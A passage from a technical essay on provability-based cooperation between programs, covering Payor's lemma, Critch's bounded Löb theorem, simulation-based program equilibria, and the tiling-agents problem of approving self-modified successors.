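Other corrections of this type fail for a general reason. Suppose an agent provably defects against DefectBot, and its rule depends only on its beliefs about the two players' moves in the current match. When it plays DefectBot, it is certain that both players defect. If two such agents meet and both are certain that both will defect, each has the same beliefs about the moves as it would against DefectBot, so each defects and their certainty is correct. Mutual defection is therefore consistent with the four axioms and the agents' rules, so no proof from these can show that the agents cooperate.

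A safer rule therefore has to use information beyond the two moves. It could test the opponent against a third program, as PrudentBot does. Suppose an agent cooperates exactly when it believes both that □E→E and that its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. DefectBot would not, so the agent provably defects against it. When the agent plays CooperateBot, the second condition holds trivially and E reduces to the agent's own cooperation, so the agent cooperates by Payor's lemma. Two such agents therefore satisfy each other's second condition, and applying the lemma again shows that they cooperate with each other.

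This rule still doesn't protect against every known defector. An opponent that cooperates only with CooperateBot passes the test and exploits the agent. The agent could instead check that its opponent's code contains the same rule as its own, which excludes that opponent. But this is close to what CliqueBot does, and it brings back the problem of recognising the same rule in programs written differently.

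## Agents with limited time to search

Most of the agents so far act on whether a proof of any length exists. No program can settle this by searching, because if there is no proof, the search never ends. The notation □_k x means "x has a proof of at most k symbols". A program can decide □_k x, since there are only finitely many texts of at most k symbols. Checking them all could still take impractically long, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10^147 texts of 100 symbols. The theorems below limit the length of the proofs, not the time an agent needs to find them, so a practical agent would also need a good search method.

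### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let FairBot_k cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defect. If k is large enough, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got the case k = 10^100 wrong at first, or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

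To prove this, Critch attaches lengths to the rules for □:

- Necessitation: if x has a proof of n symbols, then ⊢□_n x.
- Distributivity: ⊢□_a(x→y) → (□_b x → □_(a+b+c) y), where the constant c is the cost of joining two proofs.
- Internal necessitation: ⊢□_n x → □_v(n) □_n x, where v(n) is the length PA needs to verify a proof of n symbols.

Critch lets proofs use abbreviations and binary numbers, so writing the number k takes only about log k symbols. He expects v(n) to grow in proportion to n in a well-designed proof system.

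**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than v(C log k) for every constant C. If PA proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k at once, then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

The theorem covers a family of statements, one for each k, because the proof must not get too long as k grows. A single proof about all k has a fixed length, and applying it to one k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, since k can be written in binary (10^100 takes 333 digits).

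The proof follows the same lines as in the unlimited case. The auxiliary sentence becomes Ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) Ψ(k) → p(k)), where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that v(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can verify that proof in v(g(k)) symbols, and combining the two gives a proof of p(k). For large k this proof has fewer than f(k) symbols, so p(k) follows by the hypothesis. This gives a single PA proof of Ψ(k) for all large k. Each instance then has a proof whose length is at most a constant multiple of log k, which is less than g(k), so □_g(k) Ψ(k) holds and p(k) follows.

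For FairBot_k, let p(k) be the statement that it cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. The program's definition gives □_k p(k) → p(k), so the copies cooperate whenever k is above k̂. Critch does not calculate k̂. At any budget, FairBot_k is as safe as the original FairBot, because it still cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objects that k̂ might be useless in practice. PA's axioms also hold in non-standard models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If k̂ were one of these, no FairBot we can run would have a large enough budget. However, Critch finds k̂ by reasoning outside PA, as the point after which some explicit functions stay above others, so k̂ is an ordinary number. If PA is sound, its theorem about all larger k then holds for every ordinary budget above k̂.

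Critch also proves that any two agents, even with unequal budgets, cooperate if both budgets are above some threshold and each agent cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof. Each agent's search limit is its own budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. The agent needs this allowance because a proof about the opponent has to write out the opponent's budget, which is part of its code. If v(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length is enough. If one FairBot's budget is too small to find a proof, it defects. The other FairBot then can't prove that the first cooperates, because that would be false, so both defect and neither exploits the other.

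### Payor's lemma with a length limit

Nobody seems to have published a full bounded version of Payor's lemma. In the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, Critch outlines one in terms of "short", "medium" and "long" proofs, but says he has not calculated the lengths precisely. The following derivation is a sketch along those lines. Let

x ↔ □_k(□_m x → x).

The outer budget, k, limits the agent's search. The inner budget, m, limits the proofs of x that the agent's hypothesis is about. The six lines of Payor's proof become:

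1. ⊢ x → (□_m x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □_m x → □_(m+c)(□_m x → x), because adding line 1 to a proof of x costs some number c of extra symbols.
3. ⊢ □_(m+c)(□_m x → x) → x, by the definition of x, if k is at least m+c.
4. ⊢ □_m x → x, from lines 2 and 3. Let N be the length of the whole proof up to here.
5. □_k(□_m x → x) is true, if k is at least N.
6. x is true, by its definition.

So the outer budget k must be at least m+c and at least N, where m is the inner budget. If c were 500 and N were 20,000, k would have to be at least 20,000 when m is 10,000, and at least 1,000,500 when m is 1,000,000. N hardly depends on m, because lines 1 to 4 refer to all proofs of at most m symbols without including the text of any of them.

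Three steps need care before this counts as a theorem. First, c and N are not quite constant. The sentences contain the numbers k and m, so c and N grow slowly with log k and log m. Second, N has to include a proof that the agent's code implements the definition of x, which could be long for a complicated program. Third, PA has to prove line 2 once, as a general fact about joining proofs, because going through the possible proofs of x one by one would make N far too large.

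The sketch doesn't use v(n), because the agent finds the proof of line 4 where the original proof applied necessitation in line 5. Verification costs matter only when someone else has to prove that the agent acted. The sketch also works for one particular pair of budgets, whereas the bounded Löb theorem needs a statement about all k. Payor's lemma is therefore considerably easier to bound than Löb's theorem.

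Two agents with different budgets can still cooperate if one agent's outer budget covers the other's *inner* budget. Suppose there is a proof within A's inner budget that A cooperates. Adding c symbols turns it into a proof of the sentence that B is looking for. If B's outer budget covers this longer proof, then PA proves that B cooperates whenever A's cooperation has a proof within A's inner budget. A finds the PA proof and cooperates. If B's budget is large enough to verify what A found, B can prove that A cooperates, and B cooperates too.

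The argument requires at least one agent's outer budget to cover the other's inner budget, but not both. If each agent's outer budget exceeds its own inner budget by c, the agent with the larger inner budget meets this requirement. An agent with an outer budget of 50,000 symbols and an inner budget of 1,000 can therefore cooperate with one whose budgets are 1,001,000 and 1,000,000, provided that 50,000 symbols are enough for the proof itself.

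### Which budget should be larger?

The proof requires k to exceed m, but this condition weakens the agent's protection. When proof length is unlimited, a Payor-style agent that acts on a proof makes its own cooperation provable, so its hypothesis □A comes true. With limits, A can act on a proof of k symbols even though the shortest proof that A cooperates has more than m symbols. In that case, the hypothesis A relied on, □_m A, is false.

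An opponent could exploit this by cooperating only if there is a proof of at most m symbols that A cooperates, and by having code so convoluted that A needs almost k symbols to prove that the opponent follows this rule. A finds its proof and cooperates. Proving that A cooperates presumably requires verifying A's long proof, which takes more than m symbols, so the opponent defects.

If k is much larger than m, A even cooperates with DefectBot. Its rule then amounts to A ↔ □_k ¬□_m A. No proof of A has at most m symbols. If one did, A would be true, so PA would have proved ¬□_m A, which would be false. PA can prove that no such proof exists by checking every text of at most m symbols. The length of this check is roughly exponential in m, and if k is that large, A finds the proof and cooperates.

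The group rule, which checks □_k(□_m E→E), can fail even sooner. If one member is a known defector, PA refutes E, so a proof of E with m symbols would yield an only slightly longer proof of a contradiction. PA can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of PA's proof of this grows at most polynomially in n. An outer budget k polynomially larger than the inner budget m is therefore enough for the other members to prove □_m E→E and cooperate with the defector.

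In the comments on Critch's post, Payor proposes giving bounded agents a larger inner budget. His agent tries progressively longer proofs, and when it considers proofs of i symbols, it assumes that its own cooperation is provable in i+C symbols, for some constant C. The idea is that if i symbols are enough to show that the opponent would cooperate back, only slightly more are needed to show that the agent cooperates. Given Critch's estimate of how many symbols verification takes, the inner budget probably has to be a multiple of i instead of i plus a constant.

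The agent is safe if the allowance m is large enough to verify the proof of □_m A→B that it acts on. In that case □_m A is true, so by soundness B is true too. But line 3 of the sketch then fails, because m+c is larger than k.

Such an agent still cooperates with its copy when k is large, but the argument uses Löb's theorem. A proof of x with slightly fewer than k symbols gives a proof of □_m x→x with at most k symbols, which makes x true. This is the hypothesis of the bounded Löb theorem. So restoring the simple safety guarantee, which is lost with the budgets that allow Payor's short proof, requires Löb's theorem again. Payor states without proof that his agents cooperate with each other and with bounded FairBots when the budgets are large enough. He also thinks the assumption about the agent's own cooperation is too strong and could be weakened.

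### Running the opponent instead

Simulation can stop the loop without any proofs. The ε-grounded FairBot in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. With ε = 0.05, a match between two copies is 20 levels deep on average, counting the program that makes the real move, and has about a 0.6% chance of going deeper than 100 levels. The level that stops the chain cooperates, and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

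The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. It scores 0.95 on average, and DefectBot scores 1.10, which is less than the 2 DefectBot would have scored by cooperating. More generally, if an opponent cooperates with probability q, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε+(1−ε)q, and the opponent scores 1+2ε+(1−2ε)q on average. For any ε below one half, this score is highest when q = 1. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

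An agent with a smaller ε concedes less to its opponent but takes longer to run. Filan (2026), interviewing Oesterheld in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, described the long chain of identical calls as a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth at random and skip the calls.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) argues that the proof-based and ε-grounded approaches are compatible. Suppose a proof-based agent plays an ε-grounded FairBot. Let A be the statement that the agent cooperates, and B the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot copies the agent whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, so PA proves that B is equivalent to A. If the agent is an ordinary FairBot, its rule becomes A ↔ □A, and it cooperates by Löb's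 theorem. If the agent is Payor-style, its rule becomes A ↔ □(□A→A), and it cooperates by Payor's lemma.

### Three or more players

The original program may never finish running when there are more than two players. With three players, each program has to run two others, so at ε = 0.05 each call leads to 1.9 new calls on average, and the calls multiply faster than they stop. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains that with n opponents, each call leads to n(1−ε) new calls on average.

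Simulating one randomly chosen opponent limits the number of calls but can make it unclear who is to blame. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (AAAI 2025) gives an example in which player 1 can punish either of the other two players by taking points from one and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 doesn't know whom to punish, because player 2 may have started it or may be punishing player 3.

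The paper's solution is to treat random numbers as part of a program's input. All players receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game it simulates. If T is 0, it moves immediately. Otherwise it runs every player, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs then get smaller counts, and all of them stop at the same number in the list. A program can't tell whether it is making the real move or being simulated, so it can't behave well only in simulations.

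Without further changes, the expected running time is infinite when ε is below one half, even though the programs stop with probability 1. But most of the simulations are repeats. If the programs store the results, each round needs only one new simulation per player, for an average total of 57 with three players and ε = 0.05. The expected running time is then finite and grows polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the players' strategies are quick to compute.

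With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve almost everything that programs comparing source code can. In any game, if the players can reach a set of average payoffs by coordinating their moves, and each player gets more than it could secure if all the others tried to punish it, then some equilibrium of these programs gives the players those payoffs.

When each player has only private random numbers, this is no longer true. The 2025 paper's counterexample has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two defectors can grab 14 each, in numerical order, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability ¾, deciding with a random number that stays the same throughout another pirate's simulations. Each of the others then sees no defection with probability ¼, independently of the other. They often fail to respond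 together, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.65 whichever punishment they choose, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

More elaborate simulation programs can reach some further equilibria without shared randomness, but the paper proves that they can't reach all of them. The exception is games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. In these games, private randomness is enough because the punishments don't need to be coordinated. The game in which player 1 has to find the culprit is an example.

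### What the agents must know about each other's code

A proof-based agent has to read its opponent's code and prove facts about what the code does. Neither Critch's theorem nor the bounded Payor condition helps if the code is a large neural network about which nobody can prove anything useful. Longer code also requires a longer search. But a proof gives the agent a guarantee about the opponent's move, and a bounded search always finishes, even if the opponent's program would run forever.

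A simulating agent doesn't need to understand its opponent's code, but it needs an exact copy that it can run on inputs of its choice. It also has to trust that the copy will halt, because the ε-grounded FairBot never finishes whenever it simulates an opponent that loops forever. The version for several players must also control the random numbers its opponents receive. With shared randomness, it must detect when a program uses private random numbers, so that it can punish players for hiding their choices that way.

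When programs have little time to run, their authors often have them read the text of the opponent's code. Filan took part in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forecasting site Manifold, with short JavaScript programs and a time limit. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for text that signalled cooperation, and he thinks these simple checks were better than nothing. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which he thinks the winning program contained the words that others were looking for and defected anyway.

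## Trusting one's own future decisions

In every match so far, each agent had to judge another player's program. An agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent to carry on its work, has to judge a program that will act in its place. If it acts only on proofs, it should hand over only to a successor that it can prove safe. But that successor may hand over to another program in turn, so the proof has to cover every program that could follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it *tiling* when an agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, because the design then repeats like a tile on a floor. Yudkowsky announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013).

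Payor takes up the problem in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025), with an example from Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. The designer wants X to accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but no chain of successors may lead to a program that refuses the chocolate.

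Two simple programs are safe. One accepts the chocolate and refuses every successor, so it can never improve. Slepnev compares this to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other accepts only exact copies of itself, much as CliqueBot does, so it rejects a successor that differs from it by one variable name.

### The Löbian obstacle

Write C(X) for "X accepts the chocolate" and S(X,Y) for "X accepts Y as its successor". Payor calls X *good* if every finite chain that starts with X, and in which each program accepts the next, consists of programs that accept the chocolate. It follows that

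good(X) ↔ C(X) ∧ (for every Y, S(X,Y) → good(Y)).

This line cannot be the definition, because "good" appears on the right-hand side without a box around it, and the diagonal lemma does not cover that case. Defining good(X) through finite chains avoids the circularity.

FairBot suggests an obvious design. Let Bot accept the chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when □good(Y). If PA is sound, Bot is good, since every program that PA proves good really is good. But PA cannot prove this. By the line above, good(Bot) amounts to

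□good(Y) → good(Y), for every Y.

Let Y be a program that always refuses the chocolate. PA refutes good(Y), so for this Y the formula is equivalent to □⊥→⊥. If PA proved good(Bot), it would prove □⊥→⊥ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, a contradiction. So Bot rejects its own copy.

The Löbian obstacle, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes it, is that an agent can trust only reasoners whose system is strictly weaker than its own. The paper points out that this also affects an agent thinking about its own future behaviour. Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (August 2012) shows what happens if each agent accepts a successor with a weaker system. Let PA(0) be PA, and let each PA(n+1) add to PA(n) the principle that whatever PA(n) proves is true. An agent that uses PA(7) can accept one that uses PA(6), which can accept one that uses PA(5), and so on. After seven handovers,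 the agent in charge uses PA(0) and can't accept any further agent of this kind. Starting from a higher number allows more handovers, but still only finitely many.

An agent could avoid the problem by working out exactly what its successor will do in every situation, but only if the successor is no cleverer than the agent. An agent that must check cases one by one can also only approve a successor much smaller than itself. In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky proposes the "Vingean Principle", that the successor's actions should appear only inside general statements, such as "every action it takes is safe". Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up this kind of reasoning in 2015 under the name *Vingean reflection*.

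### Asking for a proof at each handover

Payor's change is to put one box into the line that describes good(X):

good_new(X) ↔ C(X) ∧ (for every Y, S(X,Y) → □good_new(Y)).

A program is now good_new if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good_new. On the right, good_new appears only inside a box, so the diagonal lemma supplies it and nobody has to mention chains. Let Bot_new accept the chocolate, and let it accept Y exactly when □good_new(Y). Then:

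1. ⊢ good_new(Bot_new) ↔ (for every Y, □good_new(Y) → □good_new(Y)), by the two definitions.
2. ⊢ good_new(Bot_new), because the right-hand side of line 1 is a tautology.
3. ⊢ □good_new(Bot_new), by necessitation.

Line 3 is Bot_new's condition for accepting its own copy. The original Bot had to get from "provably good" to "good", a step Löb's theorem rules out. Bot_new only has to get from "provably good_new" to "provably good_new". Payor-style agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma likewise never have to turn □A into A, because their opponents respond to the proof.

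A misplaced box can make the definition useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a condition like ψ(Y) ↔ good(Y) ∨ □ψ(Y), which says that Y is good or provably meets this same condition. This makes □ψ(Y) → ψ(Y) provable for every Y, so by Löb's theorem PA proves ψ(Y) for every Y, including programs that refuse the chocolate. The definition of good_new avoids this because it requires outright that X accept the chocolate, so PA refutes good_new for any program that it can prove refuses.

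Payor credits the idea to a LessWrong commenter called Giles, who replied to Fallenstein's post in 2012. Giles called a program quasi-safe if it does not fail at step 0, PA proves that it does not fail at step 1, PA proves that PA proves that it does not fail at step 2, and so on. He expected that some program that accepts exactly the provably quasi-safe programs would itself be quasi-safe. Unrolling the definition of good_new one handover at a time gives much the same list of conditions.

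*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reports that Wei Dai reached the same program in a different way. His program D always accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y accepts the chocolate and that Y accepts only successors D would accept. Let g(Y) be the sentence that D tries to prove about Y. Then D accepts Z exactly when □g(Z), so the second half of g(Y) means that □g(Z) holds whenever Y accepts Z. Therefore g satisfies the equation that defines good_new.

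Whether D and Bot_new accept each other depends on whether that equation has only one solution. A commenter on Payor's post worried that it has infinitely many, in which case an agent would trust its copies but usually reject agents built on another solution. The commenter then withdrew the objection because of Löb's theorem. Suppose g and h both satisfy the equation, and let E be the statement that they agree about every program. If PA proves E, then □g(Y) and □h(Y) are equivalent for every Y, so g and h agree by the equation. Hence ⊢□E→E, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢E.

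Bot_new therefore doesn't need Löb's theorem to approve of itself, but it does need the theorem to approve of some similar programs that are equally safe. Another example is the program that accepts only exact copies of itself. For this program, good_new(X) reduces to □good_new(X), so good_new(X) is a Henkin sentence, and Bot_new accepts the program only because Löb's theorem makes Henkin sentences provable. In a logic without Löb's theorem, Bot_new would still tile, but it might reject both this program and D.

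### How much soundness is missing

Anyone who trusts PA can show that a good_new program is also good. If X is good_new, it accepts the chocolate, and PA proves good_new(Y) for any successor Y that X accepts. Since PA is sound, Y is good_new and also accepts the chocolate, and the same argument applies to Y's successor. Each step to a successor relies on PA's soundness, which Bot_new cannot use. Bot_new therefore approves its successors without trusting them in the sense given by the LessWrong entry on *tiling agents*, which describes trust as the ability to prove that later agents' conclusions will be true.

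We can measure the missing assumption in levels of consistency. Suppose that whenever a program accepts a successor or refuses the chocolate, PA can prove that it does, as it can when the program announces its answer after a finite computation. If Bot_new accepted a program Y that refuses the chocolate, PA would prove from good_new(Y) that Y accepts the chocolate and would also prove that Y refuses it, so PA would be inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that every direct successor accepts the chocolate.

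Suppose next that Y accepts the chocolate but hands control to a program Z that refuses it. PA proves good_new(Y) and that Y accepts Z, so it proves □good_new(Z). PA also proves that it can prove that Z refuses, so it proves □⊥. PA+1 doesn't exclude this, because a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency, but PA+2 does. Each further generation requires one more level, and safety for all generations at once requires assuming that every PA+n is consistent.

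All of these assumptions are needed. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove good_new for every program, so PA can't prove even the first generation safe without proving itself consistent. The original Bot, which requires a proof of good(Y), therefore rejects Bot_new.

Bot_new, by contrast, accepts Bot, and Payor shows that it accepts everything Bot accepts. Let G be the statement that every provably good program is provably good_new. Suppose PA proves G and proves that some program X is good. When X accepts a successor Y, PA can verify this, so PA proves that Y is good and, by G, that Y is good_new. This reasoning takes place within PA, so PA proves that X is good_new. Hence ⊢□G→G, and Löb's theorem gives G. The step from "X accepts Y" to "X provably accepts Y" is the legibility property X→□X, applied to approving a successor.

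### Successors that fail the test

Payor gives an example of a harmless program that Bot_new turns away. It accepts Y when there is a proof that a proof of good_new(Y) *exists*, which is □□good_new(Y). To approve it, Bot_new needs a proof that

□□good_new(Y) → □good_new(Y), for every Y.

If Y is a program that refuses the chocolate, this becomes □□⊥→□⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it proves □⊥, and it does not prove □⊥ if it is sound. Yet if PA is sound, the rejected program accepts exactly the same successors as Bot_new. The rejected program is the counterpart of the agent that cooperates when □□B holds, against which PrudentBot defects.

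A successor that searches for proofs in PA+1 fails for the same reason, because a contradiction in PA+1 is equivalent to □□⊥. Bot_new can hand over to a program with the same axioms or weaker ones, so its successors don't have to get weaker at each step, as they do in Fallenstein's ladder. But it can't hand over to a program with an extra axiom, even if that axiom is that PA is consistent.

Slepnev's own program is slightly more permissive than Bot_new. It accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself, where refusing the chocolate is losing in one step, accepting a program that refuses it is losing in two, and so on. Like Bot_new, it needs one level of consistency for each generation. The program that relies on a proof of a proof needs one more level, so Slepnev's program and Bot_new both reject it as a direct successor. But Slepnev's program, unlike Bot_new,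 accepts an intermediary that hands over only to the proof-of-a-proof program, because the extra generation provides the extra level.

Yudkowsky objected to self-referential solutions of this type in 2012, in response to Dai's early attempts. Such solutions have a special rule for the decision to modify oneself, but an agent can also create its successor by ordinary actions, such as building a copy of itself out of transistors, and the special rule wouldn't apply to the copy. Bot_new has the same weakness, because its test works only on programs that face the same two questions. Payor says the change is brittle. It works because an extra box happens to fit just before the successor begins its own search for proofs, and he would like an underlying theory that produces such arrangements without anyone designing them by hand.

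### Why a later proof is easier to promise

Payor attributes the difference between the two programs to the length of proofs. Bot looks for one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. Bot_new only needs to show that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof at that time, of whatever length is needed.

Arithmetic has a similar gap between proving each case and proving all cases at once. For any sentence x and any particular number n, PA proves that if x has a proof of at most n symbols, then x is true. It does this either by using such a proof to prove x or by checking the finitely many candidates to show that none exists. But PA generally has no single proof that covers every n, since that would give it □x→x. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions a related fact about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For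 each finite set of its own axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and every proof in ZFC uses only finitely many axioms, but by Gödel's theorem ZFC can't prove that all its axioms are consistent together.

In a footnote, Payor adds that Löb's theorem fails if one has only a family of proofs, one for each length, and says he lacks a clear explanation of why. If the proofs in the family can be arbitrarily long, the case x = ⊥ explains the failure. For each n, PA proves that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, so if such a family were enough for Löb's theorem, PA would prove ⊥. Critch's bounded version of the theorem accordingly starts from a single proof about all k.

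His diagnosis needs a qualification. A short proof can show that proofs of every length are reliable when they belong to a weaker system. For any given finite set of PA's axioms, for example, PA has a single proof that no proof from those axioms, however long, ends in a contradiction. The trouble arises when a system has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. good_new also doesn't refer to length. It lets the agent act without proving that the later proofs are reliable, and leaves that judgment to whoever already trusts PA.

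Fallenstein's solution from 2012 lets the agent draw conclusions from its successor's proofs. It adds a symbol K, which stands for an unspecified number, and an axiom scheme under which any statement the system proves is true with K−1 in place of K, provided K is above 0. The agent accepts a program if the system proves it safe for K steps. The agent can prove that any program accepted by a copy of itself is provably safe for K steps, and so actually safe for K−1. One handover followed by K−1 safe steps makes K safe steps, so the agent accepts the copy.

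The first version of the proof contained an error, and Fallenstein posted a corrected one later in August 2012. The corrected version's axioms are true whichever ordinary number K stands for, so the agent is safe for any number of steps. Each use of a successor's proof uses up one step, but because K is unspecified, the agent never runs out, as an agent that starts with PA(7) does when it reaches PA(0). This comes closer to trust than Bot_new does, but it requires an axiom about a number whose meaning to the agent is obscure. Payor mentions this approach as a source of lessons for the theory he is looking for.

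### Changing the logic

Another response is to stop using provability as the criterion for acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Nik Weaver, considers agents that may act only when they have proved a sentence that permits the action. Ideally, these agents could infer A from "there is a proof of A". Weaver points out that, by Löb's theorem, no consistent extension of the system can include that inference in general for its own proofs. Deleting every mention of provability before checking whether a sentence permits an action doesn't help either, because it can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, "If PA proves that it is consistent, then PA is inconsistent" is true, but deleting the mentions of provability turns it into the claim that a truth implies a contradiction. Weaver therefore adds a separate notion of *assertibility*,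 with weaker rules, and shows that sound systems of this kind can in effect verify their own soundness.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) does something similar for logics of knowledge and belief. It shows that several standard logics, used in many models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once the language contains self-referential sentences, and it proposes two replacements. Payor's approach is more conservative than either because it leaves PA unchanged and changes only what the agent has to prove. The agent therefore still cannot rely on its own proofs.

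### Trust in later beliefs

One reader of Payor's post asked whether the agent could accept a small risk of failure. If each generation has a 1% chance of producing a successor that refuses the chocolate, the probability that none refuses in 100 generations is only about 37%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain is. The agent would then need a proof that the risks shrink fast enough.

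Payor replied that someone still has to explain why the probabilities deserve trust. The best candidate he knows of is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market where no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from limited losses. Logical inductors have a property that Löb's theorem rules out for PA. If a logical inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement probability p, then in the long run the probability it gives the statement on that supposition approaches p, even though it doesn't yet know what its later self will have worked out.

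The result holds only in the limit. Payor notes that a mistaken or even adversarial influence on the probabilities can do only a finite amount of damage in total, but the result gives no time by which the damage will end. An agent that has to approve a successor now therefore has no guarantee about the current probabilities.

Trusting a later self's beliefs is also different from trusting its actions. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling theorem for agents that choose their actions with a logical inductor. In the long run, such an agent doesn't expect to gain by handing its next few decisions to another program. The theorem covers only a fixed number of decisions, and only programs whose choices the agent can efficiently compute in advance. The second restriction excludes most of the cases that the Vingean Principle is about. The theorem also assumes that the agent can already judge what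 its best action is worth, even after another program has been acting for it.

### Demski's theorems about trust

Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian, proof-based approach to tiling because results about probability seemed likely to be strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, accordingly define trust by preference. One decision-maker trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if the agent at each moment trusts itself at later moments in this sense. They also want the definition to cover people's trust in AI systems and an AI system's willingness to let people change it.

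Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT 1.1, the later of its two versions, chooses one policy for all situations. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on the agent's outward behavior and not on how it reaches its decisions. Then for every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it and earns the same payoff, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to rely at one moment on what it will decide at another.

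In UDT 1.0 an agent chooses only its current action at each moment, so its choices at different moments can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green at the other moment, then pressing green is worth 10q dollars on average and pressing red is worth 5(1−q). It presses red whenever q is below one third. If q is that low at both moments, the agent presses red twice, as it expected to, and gets $5 instead of $10. An agent in this position would have a reason to rewrite itself into UDT 1.1.

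The simplest theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps do not occur. Demski and his co-authors criticize their own result because the agent trusts itself only by assuming, without justification, that its decisions are good. Their third theorem improves on this. The agent knows that it follows the rule of UDT 1.0 at other moments, but not which actions the rule will produce, and it concludes that it has nothing to gain from forcing any of those actions. In this theorem, each self-modification may change the response to only one observation.

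The argument now depends on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to value "whatever turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best specific option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle. Some later research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, consider an agent whose estimate is too low by a small amount ε. The theorem then fails by at most ε, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most that amount. The preference disappears only if the agent learns to estimate the value of its choices accurately for every decision it could modify.

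The UDT agent therefore has much the same limitation as Bot_new, which can't establish that what its successor proves is true. The UDT agent can't establish that what it will later judge best is as good as it should be. In both cases, the theorem depends on a guarantee from outside the agent.

Payor's lemma may be more useful for the assumption about coordination. Demski expects cooperation to play a part in important tiling results, and he is optimistic that the lemma can replace Löb's theorem there. In the two-button example, let E be the statement that the agent presses green at both times, and suppose that at each time it presses green if it can prove □E→E and red otherwise. This is Critch's rule for a group whose members are one agent at two times. By Payor's lemma, the agent presses green both times and gets $10. This also holds when □ stands for belief above a threshold, whatever the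 agent initially believes about its choice at the other time. The designer still has to supply the target E, which UDT was supposed to find by itself.

The rule has the same defect when one agent chooses at two moments as when several players choose together. Suppose a fault makes the agent press red at the first moment, and the agent knows this at the second. If □ stands for belief, the agent then presses green anyway, just as players following the group rule cooperate with a known defector. It gets nothing, although pressing red would have earned $5. If □ stands for provability in PA, it presses red at the second moment. So in the probabilistic setting that Demski prefers, the agent would first need some other way to check that its earlier or later self follows the rule.
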